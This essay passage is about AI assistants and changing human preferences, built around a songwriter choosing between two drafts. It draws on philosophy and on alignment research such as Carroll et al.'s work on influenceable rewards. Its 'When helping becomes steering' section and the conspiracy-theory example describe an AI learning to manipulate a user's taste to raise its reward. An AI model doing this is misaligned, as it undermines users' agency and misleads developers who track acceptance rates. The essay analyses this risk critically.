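L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends have done it and love it, but you can't know what it is like until you try, and afterwards you would care about different things. Paul argues that you can't assign the outcome a value from your own point of view beforehand, so you can't use the usual method of comparing expected values. You can still decide whether you want to discover who you would become. Your friends' enthusiasm is weak guidance, because the change itself may have produced it.

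Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat what they will like in the future as one more uncertainty and average over it. The arithmetic works, as the two drafts show, but someone still has to supply the probabilities and decide how much each future self should count. Most songs change a person much less than becoming a vampire would. Three minutes with the bold draft will tell the songwriter a good deal about it and probably leave them much the same person. Paul's problem is more serious if they are deciding whether to give up ballads and spend three years learning to write for choirs.

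Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class hoping to come to love classical music. The student can't yet give that love as a reason, and a reason like wanting an easy grade would miss the point. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the student only partly grasps. The student knows these reasons are inadequate and expects to have better ones later.

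On this view, a low score for the bold draft need not count against it. If the songwriter has said they want to learn to hear what other people hear in choral music, the assistant has a reason to play them choral drafts that the model predicts they will dislike. But an assistant could abuse the same reasoning to defend any draft the songwriter hates, by claiming they will come to like it. Callard's account provides some protection because the songwriter must already have started aspiring to appreciate that kind of music, which an assistant can't do on their behalf.

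Unprecedented work poses a further difficulty. A student of classical music can learn from people who already love it, and a good teacher can tell them when they are missing something, but a songwriter inventing a new style has nobody more experienced in it to confirm that it is worth valuing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which suit its role, rather than with the person's preferences. A good assistant doesn't carry preferences over from one context to another without good reason. It accepts that some options may be impossible to rank, and it helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It also lets the person's values grow through exploration and reflection, without manipulation. With the two drafts, such an assistant would tell the songwriter that its experience with ballads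 is little help here, then play both and say what it can about each.

An assistant must allow acceptable changes of value and avoid manipulative ones, but these standards are vague about how to tell them apart, which is where the songwriter most needs clarity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the line is hard to draw. They reply that people can judge concrete cases of assistance without a theory, and that developers already train chatbots on such judgements about helpfulness and harm. They leave the standards for society to decide. Even with a defined role, the assistant would still need a model of the songwriter's taste to produce two drafts worth hearing.

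### When helping becomes steering

An assistant rewarded for every draft the songwriter accepts has an incentive to make the songwriter's taste easier to satisfy, just as a recommender rewarded for engagement does with its users. Suppose each of its drafts now has a 30% chance of being accepted. The assistant could use two drafts to coax the songwriter towards big, simple choruses, which it writes well. Each of those two drafts would have a 10% chance of being accepted, and each later draft would have an 80% chance. Over ten drafts, serving the present taste gets an average of 3 acceptances, while changing it gets 6.6 and is ahead by the third draft. An assistant could learn to do this without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour is rewarded.

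A developer watching the acceptance rate would think the assistant was getting better at its job. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what happens when a person's reward function can change and an AI's actions can change it. In one of their examples, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, who values them at 100 and being left alone at −100. The totals over three steps depend on which Bob does the judging:

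| Whose judgement counts | AI leaves Bob alone | AI always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The initial Bob wants the AI to leave him alone, while the final Bob is delighted to have been converted. If each step is judged by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him is worth it, since two good steps outweigh one bad one. Most people would still side with the initial Bob. Carroll and colleagues give a second, mathematically identical example. Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana. A formula that uses only the rewards can't treat Bob and Diana differently.

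Always deferring to the initial self also causes problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though it made him miserable.

It might also stop a person from exploring. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. If θ is the share of a player's preference that goes to handling onions, each onion they deliver moves it halfway to 1:

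new θ = (1 + θ) / 2

A player who starts out caring only about plates has a θ of 0, and picking up one onion raises it to 0.5. A robot that judges everything by the player's initial taste therefore has a reason to stop them from picking up that onion. This is one of the few formal models in which doing something changes what a person likes, as writing songs may change a songwriter's taste. An assistant that judged everything by the songwriter's logged preferences would likewise have a reason to keep them away from choirs, in case they enjoyed writing for one.

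A developer could instead limit how far ahead the assistant plans. In the chorus example, an assistant that looked only two drafts ahead would have no reason to change the songwriter's taste. But short-term planning can also fail. A recommender that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, which gets that click but makes people trust the recommender less later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals lets an AI act only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa. It would even forbid playing both drafts if doing nothing meant developing the safe one, because a songwriter who turned out to dislike the bold draft would have lost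 0.1.

An assistant can still help despite these limits. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and that their own model has no direct way to record what people think about being influenced. A songwriter can say, "Push me on harmony, but don't talk me into simpler choruses." The songwriter might later disagree, but the assistant would at least know which changes they had invited at the time. Yudkowsky's advice to be slow to act on a predicted "yes" and quick to heed a "no" also applies. A prediction that the songwriter will come to love choirs is a poor reason to fill the album with them, but the assistant has good reason to keep a copy of the old arrangement if it predicts regret.

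### If the songwriter can't tell at first

The figure of 1.5 for playing both drafts depends on the songwriter recognising a good one immediately. But liking can rise or fall with repeated exposure. Suppose that on first hearing, the songwriter picks the bold draft half the time if it is good for them, and 20% of the time if it isn't. If a wrongly chosen bold draft is worth nothing, playing both is now worth 1.03, barely more than committing to the safe one. If the songwriter couldn't tell good from bad at all, playing both would be worth less than the safe draft, because the choice would be no better than chance and offering it subtracts 0.1.

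Waiting could help. Suppose the songwriter keeps both drafts for a week before choosing, which brings the total loss to 0.2. They now pick the bold draft 90% of the time when it is good and 5% of the time when it is bad. Suppose also that anyone who adopts the wrong draft eventually notices and goes back to the safe one, losing an amount that depends on how far the work has gone. In the original example, where a failed bold draft was worth nothing, that loss is 1.

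| Plan | Going back costs 0.1 | Going back costs 1 | Going back costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the safe draft | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commit to the bold draft | 1.52 | 0.75 | −0.95 |
| Play both and choose at once | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Play both and choose after a week | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.21 |

When going back is easy, the best plan is to start work on the bold draft and see how it goes. The songwriter learns more from working on it than from a first hearing, and loses little if it fails. When going back is hard, as it might be after hiring a choir and a studio, choosing at once is worse than playing safe. Waiting a week is then worth 0.52 more than choosing at once, compared with 0.16 when going back is easy. An assistant should therefore encourage quick experiments with a demo and slow down before the songwriter commits money or announces a new direction. It can also make going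 back easier, for instance by saving every version and recording the extra voices on separate tracks.

The numbers are invented, and the table counts every change of mind during the week as a discovery. If repeated hearing changes the songwriter's taste instead, the assistant influences the outcome by choosing which draft they hear. Giving them both drafts for the week is fairer than giving them one, though it doesn't remove the influence. Saving the files doesn't solve this either, because the songwriter can reopen the ballad but may no longer hear it as they did.

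### What developers' guidelines ask for

Some of the guidelines AI developers publish for their models are relevant to the two drafts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about how someone wants something done, but should then do it their way.

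This guidance works well once the songwriter has asked for something. If they want "something I've never done before", it suggests offering several different drafts. If they want a smoother second verse, Claude should keep the song for one singer. If they insist on keeping a chorus that Claude thinks is weak, Claude can say so and then do as they ask.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In outlining an earlier version, OpenAI listed creativity with factual accuracy among the basic standards of competent work, and put user autonomy in a section on balancing it against the risk of harm. A song with three singers harms nobody, so the songwriter should be free to ask for either draft. But that doesn't settle which draft a model should offer to someone who can't yet say what they want.

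Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. It also accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. An assistant that coaxed the songwriter towards easy choruses to get more of its suggestions accepted would fail the disclosure test, because it would be uncomfortable telling the songwriter its motive.

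Disclosure is a less helpful check when nobody has a hidden motive. An assistant playing two drafts for a songwriter has to play one first, and it could disclose the order without removing any effect on what the songwriter wants. The songwriter may not notice this effect on reflection either, because the drafts will have helped form the taste they are judging with. The assistant can at least ask the songwriter to sketch something of their own before hearing either draft, mention that the order may matter, and play the drafts in reverse order on another day.
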